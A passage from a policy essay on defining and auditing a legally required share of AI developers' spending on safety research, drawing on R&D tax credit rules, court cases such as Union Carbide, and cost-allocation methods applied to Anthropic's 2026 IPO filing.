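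A comparison of only a few models can also show relationships that don't exist. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. This apparent trade-off disappeared with eighteen models, when the correlation was 0.02. A regulator comparing the frontier models of half a dozen companies would have even less data.

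### Why a correlation cannot classify a cost

A regulator has to classify individual projects, and a benchmark's correlation with capability across models does not determine whether a particular project improves safety. If a team makes a model repeat fewer misconceptions without making it more capable, that is a safety gain, even though TruthfulQA scores generally rise with capability. Ren and colleagues similarly note that the Brier score, a measure of how well a model judges its own uncertainty, has a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across chat models but can still be useful for comparing two ways of improving the same model.

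Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not prove that work is valuable either. When the correlation is strongly negative, a developer can even improve its score without doing any safety research. More capable models know more about biological weapons, so a developer could improve its score on WMDP by releasing a less knowledgeable model.

A correlation also doesn't measure a share of cost. MT-Bench's 78.7 percent does not mean that 78.7 percent of the money spent on improving MT-Bench scores went to capability and the rest to safety. At most, an auditor could treat a high correlation as a reason to ask more questions about a project.

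### Four possible tests

A law could classify work by its stated purpose, by whether it appears on a fixed list of activities, by its measured effect, or by whether the developer would have done it anyway. Tax authorities already face some of the same choices when they decide what counts as research.

The measured-effect test needs a definition that allows for capability. If a project raises a model's safety score by ΔS and its capability score by ΔC, and each point of capability normally brings β points of safety, the additional safety gain is

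$$\Delta S - \beta\,\Delta C$$

For example, if a project raises safety by 6 points and capability by 0.4, and β is 5, the capability gain accounts for 2 of the 6 points and the project has added the other 4. Estimating β would require a set of comparable models, so the estimate would depend on which models the regulator chose.

The following five projects belong to an invented developer with a base of $6 billion, which includes the cost of all five:

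- A $200 million RLHF run. The project plan calls it alignment work. It makes a new chatbot more helpful and less willing to assist with weapons, and the safety gain is larger than capability alone would explain. The company could not sell the chatbot without it.
- A $40 million interpretability study. It looks for signs of deception and has no usable results so far. The company has no commercial reason to pay for it.
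- A $60 million evaluation of hacking ability. The developer wants to know whether its model is dangerous, but would have run the same tests to develop a cyber-defence product.
- A $150 million secure cluster. The plan describes it as protection for trade secrets, which the company would have paid for anyway. Outside testers find that the model's weights have become much harder to steal.
- A $50 million misuse filter. It blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and outside tests confirm that it works. It costs the company some customers, and the company would not have built it for commercial reasons.

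The fixed list in this example contains interpretability, evaluations of dangerous abilities, and misuse filters.

| Project | Stated purpose | Fixed list | Measured effect | Would not have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF run, $200m | Counts | No | Counts | No |
| Interpretability study, $40m | Counts | Counts | No | Counts |
| Hacking evaluation, $60m | Counts | Counts | No | No |
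| Secure cluster, $150m | No | No | Counts | No |
| Misuse filter, $50m | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| **Qualifying spending** | **$350m** | **$150m** | **$400m** | **$90m** |
| **Ratio** | **5.8%** | **2.5%** | **6.7%** | **1.5%** |

With a minimum of 5 percent, the developer complies under two of the four tests. Only the misuse filter counts under all four. The measured-effect test produces the highest total but counts neither the interpretability study nor the evaluation. Excluding them would be a serious defect, because much safety research takes years to produce a result and an evaluation does not make a model safer until someone acts on it.

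### How a developer could exploit each test

Stated purpose is the easiest test to exploit, because a company can easily rewrite a project description. It can also move a project to its safety team. Ren and colleagues observe that people often accept work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher published it. An auditor could require a plan dated before the work began and check it against the team's compute requests, its internal messages and who used the results. Protected interviews with staff would also help, since researchers usually know why their project exists.

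A fixed list gives a developer a reason to describe ordinary work in the list's terms. If the list includes "evaluations", the developer could count every benchmark run as a safety expense. It could also spend its whole minimum on the listed activity that was most useful commercially. Narrow definitions, explicit exclusions and a cap on each category would reduce both problems. The AI Futures Project faces a similar choice in its proposal to limit which AI models companies may use for AI research. It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

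The measured-effect test is open to a different kind of abuse, because developers can choose tests that flatter them. R-Judge's main score, F1, shows how easily a bad measure can mislead. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

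In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A regulator could choose several measures in advance, keep some test questions secret and require comparisons on the same underlying model. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons voluntarily, because earlier conventions of this kind broke down as benchmarks became popular, but a legal requirement might last longer.

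Asking whether the work would have happened anyway comes closest to the purpose of a spending minimum, but nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the law. A developer could game the test by keeping a safety project out of its product plans, or by postponing planned work until the law took effect. The test would also penalise developers that took safety seriously before the law required it. If a company had always planned to spend 10 percent of its budget on safety, none of that spending would count, while a careless rival could claim credit for its first safety team. Past budgets and the practices of similar companies could provide a rough baseline, though frontier developers are few and change quickly.

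A fixed list with written exclusions seems the best main test, because two auditors with the same records would be most likely to agree. Auditors could then use evidence of purpose to remove projects that fit the wording of the list but serve another aim. Measured effects would be more useful for revising the list than for deciding whether a project counts. Auditors could limit the "anyway" test to large and obviously commercial items, such as a chatbot's main RLHF run or company-wide computer security.

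### Partial credit for mixed work

Under all-or-nothing rules, small differences in classification have large effects on the ratio. In the example above, counting the RLHF run raises it by 3.3 percentage points. Partial credit would reduce this effect. If 15 percent of the human judgments used in the run concerned dangerous requests, the law could count 15 percent of the run's cost, or $30 million, as safety spending.

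That figure would be easy to audit but somewhat arbitrary, since 15 percent of the judgments might account for most of the safety benefit or very little of it. A developer could also raise the percentage by buying thousands of cheap, repetitive judgments about dangerous requests. The law could instead assign a standard percentage to each type of work, as some governments do in their budgets. That would limit disputes about individual projects, but good and bad projects of the same type would count equally.

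The AI Futures Project describes another approach, which it considers competitive with its preferred plan of making developers publish their safety work. Auditors would check that a developer was using the compute for safety research and estimate how much any resulting capability insights would improve its frontier models. The government would then adjust the minimum based on that estimate. This would avoid dividing each project into two parts, but auditors would still have to value ideas that the developer might not have used yet.

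The spillovers could be large relative to the capability research that a strict rule allows. In one scenario, the AI Futures Project allocates 70 percent of compute to customers, 25 percent to safety and 5 percent to capability research. It assumes that the safety work advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which doubles the effective amount of capability research. Although this spillover is assumed rather than measured, the scenario shows that even a spillover equal to one fifth of safety compute could matter a great deal. Gan also finds that learning about spillovers changes which allocations a regulator can accept. A sensible approach is therefore to begin with a low minimum and revise it, as the AI Futures Project recommends. It suggests starting at about 5 percent, which is low enough to be acceptable even if all the work turned out to advance capability.

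### Who should write the list

Developers know the most about current research but would benefit from a generous list of what counts as safety. Legislators have less to gain from any particular definition, but they are slow and few understand the technical questions. Independent researchers disagree with one another, though they seem the obvious alternative.

Researchers disagree substantially about what counts as safety work. Bengio and colleagues include the oversight of AI models in their one-third proposal. Ren and colleagues argue that much of the existing work on overseeing highly capable models is capability research under another name, and that alignment theory has been a counterproductive guide to safety research. Christiano thinks that some RLHF research addresses central alignment problems. A panel drawn from any one of these groups would probably produce a list that moved money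 towards its own research programme, and its members might work for organisations hoping to receive some of it.

The legislature could set broad categories and leave the detailed list to an agency, advised by a panel that includes several schools of thought and discloses its members' financial interests. Developers could propose additions, but would have to publish their reasons. The agency would need to revise the list fairly often, because a problem that needs special effort today may disappear as models improve, while new ones emerge. Frequent revision would make it harder to plan research that takes several years, so the agency could let a project that qualified when it began keep its status until an agreed end date.

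## How do tax authorities decide what counts as research?

The United States has given companies a tax credit for research since 1981, so its tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has decades of experience separating research from the ordinary work around it. Section 41 of the tax code, reproduced in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, sets the main credit at 20 percent of a company's qualifying research expenses above a yearly threshold called the "base amount" (not to be confused with the base of a safety-spending ratio). The threshold depends mostly on the company's past research spending and recent revenue, and is meant to avoid rewarding research the company would have done anyway.

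Four kinds of expense can qualify: wages, supplies, payments to use other people's computers, and 65 percent of what the company pays outside researchers. Deciding which work those expenses have to support is harder than identifying the expenses.

### The four-part test

Companies claim the credit on Form 6765. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) list four requirements:

1. The cost must be a research expense under the tax code's separate rules on deductions.
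2. The work must seek information that is technological in nature, which means that it relies on engineering, computer science, or the physical or biological sciences.
3. The company must intend to use the information in a new or improved "business component", such as a product, process, piece of software or technique that it sells or uses itself.
4. Substantially all of the work must belong to a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

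Most disputes concern experimentation. The Treasury regulation, eCFR's *§ 1.41-4 Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, requires a company to begin with real uncertainty about whether it can achieve a result, how to achieve it, or what the right design is. The company must then identify one or more alternatives and evaluate them, for instance by simulation or systematic trial and error. In one of the regulation's examples, a food company tries different materials and designs for a shredding blade because its existing material breaks when cut thinner, and this work qualifies. In another, a company that wants to paint its widgets green tests a new nozzle that the manufacturer has told it to buy. This testing does not qualify because the manufacturer has already removed the uncertainty.

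A similar line would be useful in AI safety. A team that compares several ways of training a model to admit its mistakes is experimenting, while a team that installs a supplier's standard misuse filter is not, even though the filter may prevent more harm.

The work does not have to succeed, or to add to what experts in the field already know. A careful interpretability study with no usable results could therefore pass, so this test suits early research better than one based on measured effects. Work can also qualify when the law gives the company a strong reason to do it. One example of qualifying research in the regulation is a carmaker redesigning a hood to meet government fuel-economy requirements.

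### Excluded work

Some activities do not qualify as research even if they involve experiments. The exclusions cover routine quality-control testing, routine data collection, market research, copying an existing product, and adapting one to a particular customer's needs. They also cover social science research, so they would rule out some of the work on risks to society that Bengio and colleagues included in their one-third proposal.

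Work after the start of commercial production does not qualify either. A product reaches that point when it is ready for sale or use, or when it meets the company's basic functional and economic requirements. The regulation counts debugging, troubleshooting of production equipment and trial production runs as work after that point, even when they happen earlier.

If an AI law copied these exclusions, a developer could probably not count standard benchmark runs on every new version of a model, or the monitoring of models already serving customers. This would stop developers from meeting the minimum with routine operations. But it would also exclude fixes for dangerous behaviour discovered after release, and much of the monitoring that OpenAI has presented as its main new safety effort. It would also be hard to determine when the exclusions start to apply, because developers revise their models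 continually and often use them internally before selling them. The regulation makes an exception for clinical trials of an approved drug, which can still qualify if they seek to establish a new use. An AI law might make a similar exception for investigating a newly discovered danger in a released model.

### When only part of a product qualifies

"Substantially all" means at least 80 percent of the company's research activities on a business component, measured by cost or another reasonable basis that the company applies consistently. If at least 80 percent of the activities involve experimentation, the rest can qualify too, provided they meet the rules on research expenses and are not on the list of exclusions. In the carmaker's case, 85 percent of the work involved experimentation, so all of it could count.

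If a product as a whole doesn't qualify as research, examiners apply the "shrink-back" rule. They test the most significant part of the product, then smaller parts, until one qualifies or they reach the most basic element. The regulation's example is a company that develops a new carburettor and modifies a motorcycle engine to fit it. The carburettor may qualify even if the engine work as a whole does not.

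The shrink-back rule works fairly well for AI models when the safety work produces a separate part. A chatbot's misuse filter might pass as a safety project even though the whole chatbot would not. The rule helps less when a training run changes the same internal numbers to make a model both safer and more useful, because there may be no smaller part to test.

Tax law treats software less generously if it is mainly for a company's internal use. The regulation also has a rule for software that serves both the company's own administration and outside users. The company first separates any part that serves only outsiders. It may then count 25 percent of the qualifying costs of the rest if it expects outsiders to account for at least 10 percent of its use.

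Suppose an AI law adopted the same approach for a $50 million filter. If $20 million went on blocking requests about weapons and $30 million on software that also enforced copyright and brand rules, the developer could count

$$20 + 0.25 \times 30 = 27.5$$

or $27.5 million. The 25 percent is a convention, so a filter that used the shared software for safety 10 percent of the time would get the same credit as one that used it for safety 90 percent of the time.

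### The 80 percent rule for pay

Examiners normally divide an employee's pay by time. There is an exception in the IRS's *§1.41-2. Qualified research expenses*: if at least 80 percent of an employee's pay for the year relates to qualifying work, all of it counts. If W is an employee's pay and s is the qualifying share, the amount that counts is

$$C(s)=\begin{cases} sW & \text{if } s<0.8\\ W & \text{if } s\ge 0.8\end{cases}$$

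If this rule applied to safety work, an engineer who earns $400,000 and spends 79 percent of her time on safety would add $316,000 to qualifying spending. At 80 percent she would add the full $400,000, so one more percentage point of her time, worth $4,000, would raise the total by $84,000.

A developer could gain from this rule without doing more safety work. Suppose 100 engineers, each paid $400,000, spend 40 percent of their time on safety, so $16 million of their pay qualifies. If the developer reorganises them so that 50 spend 80 percent of their time on safety and the other 50 spend none, the amount of safety work stays the same, but qualifying pay rises to $20 million because the rule rounds 80 percent up to 100. That 25 percent increase is the most the rule can add, since it doesn't round up shares below 80 percent.

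The rule saves a good deal of record-keeping, and people who specialise in safety may do it better than people who fit it in between other tasks. But it can compound with the 80 percent rule for projects. If a project qualifies in full because 80 percent of its activities are experimental, an employee who spends 80 percent of her time on it can also qualify in full, even though only 64 percent of her time may have gone to experiments. A safety law could use only one of these thresholds, or set the threshold for pay at 90 or 95 percent.

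### Rented and owned computers

The credit's rules on computer costs would be a poor model for AI. A company can count payments for computer time only if someone else owns and operates the computer, the computer is off the company's premises, and the company is not its primary user. The company must also subtract any income it receives from renting out substantially identical equipment.

The 1989 regulation's term for this arrangement is time-sharing. The modern equivalent is typically cloud hosting for software development, according to the accounting firm Plante Moran (2024). A frontier developer that rented a small part of a shared data centre might qualify, but one that took over a whole cluster for several months would probably be its primary user. Chips the developer owned would not count as supplies either, because the statute excludes property that a company writes off over time through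 depreciation.

Two developers could therefore run identical safety experiments and report very different amounts, depending on who owned the chips. Since compute can be the largest cost in AI research, a safety-spending ratio would need its own rule for counting it. Britain updated its research relief in 2023 to include cloud computing and data licences, but this does not settle how to divide a cluster's cost between projects.

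### Union Carbide and costs the company would have had anyway

Union Carbide, a chemical manufacturer, tested changes to its production methods at two plants in Louisiana in 1994 and 1995. In one project, it treated furnace coils to reduce a harmful deposit called coke. In another, it tried a different catalyst for making polyethylene in 19 production runs. It sold the products as usual and claimed the credit on all the raw materials that went into them.

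In *Union Carbide Corp. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner* (2012), the Second Circuit rejected the company's claim for a research credit on materials it would have used regardless of the research. By then, nobody disputed that the two projects were genuine research. The company argued that it had "used" all the supplies in research in the ordinary sense of the word. The judges replied that the statute covers supplies used "in the conduct of qualified research", and that Congress had created the credit to encourage research spending that companies would not otherwise make. They concluded that a credit for ordinary production materials would give the company an unintended windfall.

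Large sums can depend on this distinction. According to Mondaq, the lower court, the Tax Court, examined about $55 million of the more than $200 million in additional expenses that Union Carbide claimed, and accepted $1,045.

A safety-spending ratio would raise much the same problem for a commercial training run. A developer might spend $400 million training a new chatbot, while its safety team uses another $30 million of compute to compare three methods of stopping the model from deceiving its testers. The developer could then report all $430 million as safety spending, because it could not have done the experiments without the run. By the Second Circuit's reasoning, only the incremental cost of $30 million would count. That would be a sensible starting point for any run the developer had already planned.

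The court relied partly on the IRS's own interpretation of an ambiguous regulation, and the Supreme Court has since made judges more reluctant to defer to agencies' readings of their own rules. Judge Rosemary Pooler agreed with the result but wrote that Congress "may well have intended" to cover the disputed supplies and had failed to write the law precisely enough. A legislature that wants to count only incremental costs should therefore write that into the statute and require companies to separate them from other costs as they incur them. A practitioner quoted in International Tax Review's *Manufacturers hit by US ruling in Union Carbide R&D case* thought Union Carbide's mistake was to claim too much instead of trying in good faith to divide its supplies between research and production.

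Union Carbide also lost on a third project, a two-week test of a chemical meant to remove an impurity. The company concluded that the chemical worked, but the courts found that it had not analysed or compared the data as experimentation requires. Similarly, a developer that recorded a model's internal activity during training but never studied the recordings would have a weak claim to have done interpretability research.

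### Little Sandy Coal and the missing fraction

Little Sandy Coal was the parent of a shipbuilding company that claimed the research tax credit for 11 new vessels. Law360's *Little Sandy Coal Company, Inc v. CIR* (2021) puts the amount at $1.1 million. The vessels were the first of their kind, and the shipbuilder had never built a drydock before. Little Sandy Coal still lost in the Seventh Circuit's *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023) because it could not prove that at least 80 percent of its research activities were part of a process of experimentation.

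A shipbuilder claiming the research tax credit had to establish both its experimental work on a vessel (the numerator) and all its research activities on that vessel (the denominator). It had instead estimated how much time employees outside production spent on research. The court called these allocations arbitrary, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Shipbuilder not entitled to research tax credit, 7th Circuit affirms*. Showing that the ship was new was not enough, since a company can build a new kind of ship largely by familiar methods. DLA Piper's *What's Enough?* (2023) notes that the taxpayer bears the burden of proving its entitlement to the credit.

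Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, considers the Seventh Circuit's treatment of the 80 percent rule more favourable to taxpayers than the Tax Court's. The company still lost because it lacked evidence, which it would have needed even under a more generous formula.

The same difficulty could arise over the safety team's $30 million in the training example. Suppose its records connect $21 million to safety experiments and $3 million to product tests, and cannot explain the remaining $6 million. The proven safety share is

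$$\frac{21}{30}=70\%$$

which is below 80 percent. If the developer left the unexplained $6 million out of both numbers, the share would be 21 out of 24, or 87.5 percent, and the whole amount might appear to qualify. An auditor should keep unexplained work in the denominator, or developers would benefit from having poor records. The law could then allow the $21 million that the developer had proved, which would be fairer than allowing nothing.

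### Siemer Milling and missing records

In *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court disallowed all of an Illinois flour producer's research credits for the two years in dispute. The company had claimed them for several projects, including one on heat-treating flour. It described its aims and the work it said it had done, but the court found too little evidence that it had followed a methodical process of experimentation, with alternatives, tests and an analysis of the results.

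Siemer's failure to adequately show the experiments themselves was more basic than the shipbuilder's failure in Little Sandy Coal to show how much of its work was experimental. The judge could deny Siemer the credit without deciding that nothing useful had happened at the mill, so a company that does real research can still lose the credit because it kept poor records.

In the training example, a developer might have an invoice for $30 million and testimony from the team's leader, but no plan, no record of the three methods and no results. Under the approach in *Siemer*, it would get no credit. A team spending that much can reasonably be expected to keep a dated statement of its question, a list of runs and a short account of the results, though the rule does seem harsh for exploratory work, which often changes direction. These records would also help the next team build on the work.

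### Australia's dominant-purpose test

Australia separates "core" research activities from the activities that support them. Core activities are experiments that a company conducts to generate new knowledge and whose outcome a competent professional could not know in advance. A supporting activity usually has to be directly related to a core one. If it also produces goods or services, or is directly related to producing them, the company's dominant purpose in carrying it out must be to support the core research.

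The dominant purpose is the prevailing or most influential one. This test is more flexible than the American 80 percent rule because it doesn't depend on a fixed share of cost. The table compares both tests with simple proportional counting for three hypothetical $100 million training runs. It assumes each purpose's importance matches its share of the cost, and it leaves out shrink-back.

| Safety share of the run | Proportional counting | 80 percent rule | Dominant purpose |
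|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $30m | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $60m | $0 | $100m |
| 85% | $85m | $100m | $100m |

The tests' results differ most for the middle run. The assumption behind the table may also fail in practice, because a company might start a run mainly to study deception but spend most of its budget on ordinary training. A dominant-purpose test can account for that aim, but only if an auditor can judge the company's motives. The test would be most useful for excluding plainly commercial runs. Union Carbide's production runs would very likely have failed it, since the company was making products it meant to sell anyway.

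### What Britain found when it audited at random

To test the reliability of claims for research tax relief, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), opened enquiries into 500 randomly chosen claims by small and medium-sized companies for 2020–21. The results, published in July 2023, showed that about half of the claims contained some error or fraud. HMRC estimated that 24.4 percent of the money spent on the scheme for smaller companies went on invalid claims. Across that scheme and the one used mainly by larger companies, the figure was 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion.

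HMRC's earlier estimates, which did not rest on random audits, had been below 5 percent. The difference is a strong argument for selecting some safety claims for audit at random, because inspectors who examine only suspicious cases can miss ordinary errors in the rest.

The estimated rate rose slightly the following year, to 17.6 percent. Meanwhile, HMRC increased its compliance staff, and from August 2023 it required every claimant to submit details of its projects and costs and to name a responsible senior officer and any adviser who had helped with the claim. The government also made the relief for smaller companies less generous, and later merged most of the two schemes. In its 2024–25 accounts, HMRC estimated error and fraud at about 6 percent, but that figure depends partly on projections of how well the changes worked, so it is weaker evidence than a completed set of random audits.

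The British rates may not apply to frontier AI developers, which have larger finance departments than most small companies and would expect closer inspection. If 24.4 percent of a developer's reported safety spending were invalid, a ratio of 5 percent would fall to about 3.8 percent. There are also far too few frontier developers to sample companies as HMRC did, so an auditor would have to sample projects at random within each company, giving the largest projects a greater chance of selection to avoid missing a few expensive training runs.

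### Reporting by project

The IRS now also requires more detail before an audit starts. For tax years beginning after 2025, most companies that claim the credit must complete Section G of Form 6765, which breaks their expenses down by business component. They list components in descending order of cost until they have covered at least 80 percent of their qualifying expenses or listed 50 components, then combine the rest in one entry. For each listed component, they report spending on supplies, rented computers, outside research, and the wages of people who did, directly supervised or directly supported the research.

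Certain small businesses are exempt, as are companies that claim on an original return and have no more than $1.5 million in qualifying expenses and $50 million in average annual revenue. A corporate group must also give a breakdown for each of its companies (KPMG, 2025), which makes it easier to see where the research took place.

A safety law could use the same method. The hypothetical developer with five projects could report $350 million of safety spending if projects were classified by stated purpose, and it would need to individually list projects worth at least $280 million of that. It would list its RLHF run, hacking evaluation and misuse filter, and put the $40 million interpretability study in the combined entry. An auditor could quickly see where most of the money went, but would not see details of the smaller projects, where a developer might hide doubtful items.

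Section G has two weaknesses that an AI law should avoid. The first is that ordinary returns give a project's name, type and cost but don't explain what was uncertain. According to Plante Moran, a 2024 draft would have had companies explain the type of research in writing, but the IRS now requires this only on amended returns that add a claim or increase an earlier one. The second is a shortcut for companies with assets of at least $10 million whose audited accounts show research spending separately. They can enter a figure from those accounts on a single line, and if that line covers 80 percent of their qualifying expenses, they do not have to list any projects. Frontier developers might well be able to use such a shortcut, and theirs are the projects a safety regulator would most want to see.

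### Where the comparison breaks down

Tax examiners decide whether work is research without considering whom it benefits. An experiment that makes a model better at writing code can pass the four-part test as easily as one that makes it harder to misuse, because better performance and better reliability are both acceptable aims. The IRS might therefore accept a whole RLHF project without having to separate its safety purpose from its commercial one. An AI law could use the tax test's requirements for uncertainty, alternatives and records to establish that a project was research, but it would need a separate definition of safety.

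Companies also choose whether to claim the credit, so they can leave out a project that is badly documented or hard to classify and lose only the tax saving. A developer subject to a minimum ratio would have a similar choice about qualifying spending, and a law could reasonably require it to prove every item. But the law could not allow the same choice about the base, because leaving out a project there would raise the developer's ratio. The regulator would need a complete record of research spending, including projects the developer would rather not discuss, and tax examiners' experience with voluntary claims is less useful for that.

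A tax credit and a safety-spending ratio also create different incentives. With the 20 percent credit, an extra $1 million of qualifying expenses above the base amount is worth at most $200,000, however much the company spends on research. Under a safety-spending ratio, the value of an extra dollar depends on how close the developer is to the minimum. If the base is $6 billion and the minimum is 5 percent, reclassifying another $6 million of research as safety would gain nothing for a developer at 8 percent, but it would bring a developer at 4.9 percent up to the minimum and might spare it the whole penalty. Chinese companies faced a similar threshold in a tax scheme for research-intensive firms, and some reached it by relabelling administrative costs as research.

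## How can the cost of shared compute be divided?

Outsiders can estimate fairly well what it costs to serve Claude's customers from Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October 2026, but the filing gives no comparable figure for safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks this spending down further, combining figures from the accounts with its own estimates.

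| First half of the year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |

In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. In another passage, quoted by Gan, Anthropic says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This is sensible for chips that can switch between jobs, but the company's ordinary planning may not produce the numbers a safety-spending ratio needs. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but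 it relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

A regulator could start from these accounts, but Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy and that the information in it may change.

### Why there is no single correct division

Accountants call a cost "joint" when it serves several purposes. Suppose a developer wants to give a new model two kinds of post-training (training that follows the initial, most general stage). Capability post-training would make the model better at writing software and would cost $700 million alone. Safety post-training would teach it to refuse dangerous requests and admit its mistakes, and would cost $400 million alone. One combined run would cost $900 million, because the two kinds of training can share much of the computation.

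The developer would save $200 million by dropping only the safety training, or $500 million by dropping only the capability training. It could save the remaining $200 million only by cancelling the whole run. Invoices and chip records cannot show which purpose caused that remaining cost, because either one alone would have required it.

The problem predates AI. In the 1930s, the Tennessee Valley Authority had to divide the cost of dams that controlled floods, improved navigation and generated electricity. Engineering data could not determine how much of the concrete to attribute to each purpose.

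Some divisions are still clearly unreasonable. If safety's share were more than $400 million, it would exceed the cost of doing the safety work separately. If it were less than $200 million, capability's share would exceed the $700 million that capability training costs alone. Economists call the set of divisions that avoid both results the core. Here, safety's share in the core is between $200 million and $400 million, so charging the whole $900 million to safety is far outside it.

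The bottom of that range is safety's incremental cost, which is the cost of the combined run minus the cost of the capability run. The top is safety's stand-alone cost. Neither method can divide the whole bill. Charging both purposes their incremental costs would leave $200 million of the developer's $900 million unallocated, and charging both their stand-alone costs would allocate $1.1 billion. Either method can still be used for a safety-spending ratio, which requires a figure only for safety.

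The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the full cost. Each purpose's share is the average of the cost it adds across every order in which the purposes could join the run. Safety adds $400 million if it joins first and $200 million if it joins after capability, so its share is $300 million. Capability adds $700 million if it joins first and $500 million if it joins after safety, so its share is $600 million.

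With more than two purposes, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[c(S\cup\{i\})-c(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all n purposes and c(S) is the cost of a run that serves only the purposes in S. The bracket is what purpose i adds to that run, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those purposes come before it.

Shapley proved that only his rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total cost, a purpose that never adds any cost must have a share of zero, and two purposes that always add the same cost must have equal shares. Dividing the costs of two runs separately and adding the results must also give the same shares as dividing their combined cost. The conditions are attractive, but a legislator could reject the idea that safety and capability deserve equal treatment. If the law is meant to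 produce safety work that would not otherwise happen, the incremental cost is a closer measure of what the public gets.

### What the choice does to the ratio

In this example, the developer also spends $300 million on compute that only its safety researchers use. The table below shows its qualifying spending as a percentage of each of the two main totals in Anthropic's half-year accounts. The post-training run and the $300 million are invented, so the percentages are not estimates of Anthropic's own ratio.

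| Method for the combined run | Safety's share of the run | Qualifying spending | Share of $5.93bn | Share of $8.95bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | $200m | $500m | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Shapley value | $300m | $600m | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| Stand-alone cost | $400m | $700m | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Whole run | $900m | $1,200m | 20.2% | 13.4% |

The developer does the same safety work in all eight cases, but whether it meets a 10 percent minimum depends on the allocation method and the base. With the smaller base, it fails if it uses incremental cost and passes if it uses any other method. With the larger base, it passes only if it counts the whole run as safety.

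The Shapley result is also very close to the legal minimum, and the $5.93 billion base is an estimate. It assumes that free access to Claude cost $640 million, the ceiling given by Tom's Hardware. If free access cost less than $570 million, the base would be more than $6 billion and the developer would fall below the minimum.

### Choosing the base

Research compute is a natural base for a rule meant to change the balance between safety and capability research, but using it requires the split that Anthropic does not disclose. Internal use is especially hard to classify. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. The compute used to write that code could count as research, product development or general administration. A developer near its minimum would prefer to count it as administration,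 because that would shrink the base.

Total compute is harder to dispute, since it appears in the accounts as a single line. But the same percentage of total compute would equal a larger share of research compute at some companies than at others. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's. A minimum of 6 percent of all compute would therefore have equalled about 10 percent of research compute at Anthropic and about 12 percent at OpenAI. The proportions also change quickly within one company. Training, research and internal use took at least 52 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66 percent a year later.

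Total compute still seems the better base for a first law, provided that legislators choose a correspondingly lower percentage.

Either base should include the compute a developer uses, whether or not it owns the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes use from ownership in its estimates because some developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies. A base limited to owned chips would leave out this rented capacity.

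Contracts for future capacity should stay out of the base because they can be far larger than any plausible amount of current safety spending. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030.

Even actual spending can jump within a few months. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $5.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Gan, and rose to about $10 billion in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. If a developer with the same expenses had spent a steady $300 million per quarter on safety compute, its ratio would have fallen from 5.4 percent to about 3 percent. This is another reason to measure the ratio over a full year.

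### The model that safety researchers start from

Safety researchers usually work on a model that the company has already pre-trained for commercial use. Suppose the pre-training cost $2 billion. The incremental cost for safety is zero, because the company would have trained the model anyway. The stand-alone cost for safety is the full $2 billion, because the researchers would have needed the same model even if nobody else had wanted it.

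The Shapley value produces a very generous safety credit here, though it looks like a moderate compromise in the post-training example. Both purposes need the same model, so the method assigns half of its cost to each. Adding the safety half, $1 billion, to the $600 million of qualifying spending from the table would raise the developer's ratio from 10.1 to 27 percent of research compute. The developer could claim the same kind of credit for every new model that its safety team studied.

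A law should therefore exclude the cost of pre-training a commercial model and count only the compute that safety researchers use once the model exists. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly when it refused Union Carbide a credit for its ordinary production materials. The law should make an exception for models that a developer trains purely for experiments, such as a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can test ways of detecting deception. If the developer later used such a model in a product, the regulator could withdraw the credit.

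The law should require companies to value a safety team's use of existing models at the cost of the compute rather than at customer prices. A safety team might, for example, use Claude to check thousands of conversations for signs of misbehaviour. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers who paid it $16.29 billion, almost seven times as much. If the safety team's use took $50 million of compute, valuing it at customer prices would turn it into about $340 million.

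### Idle capacity

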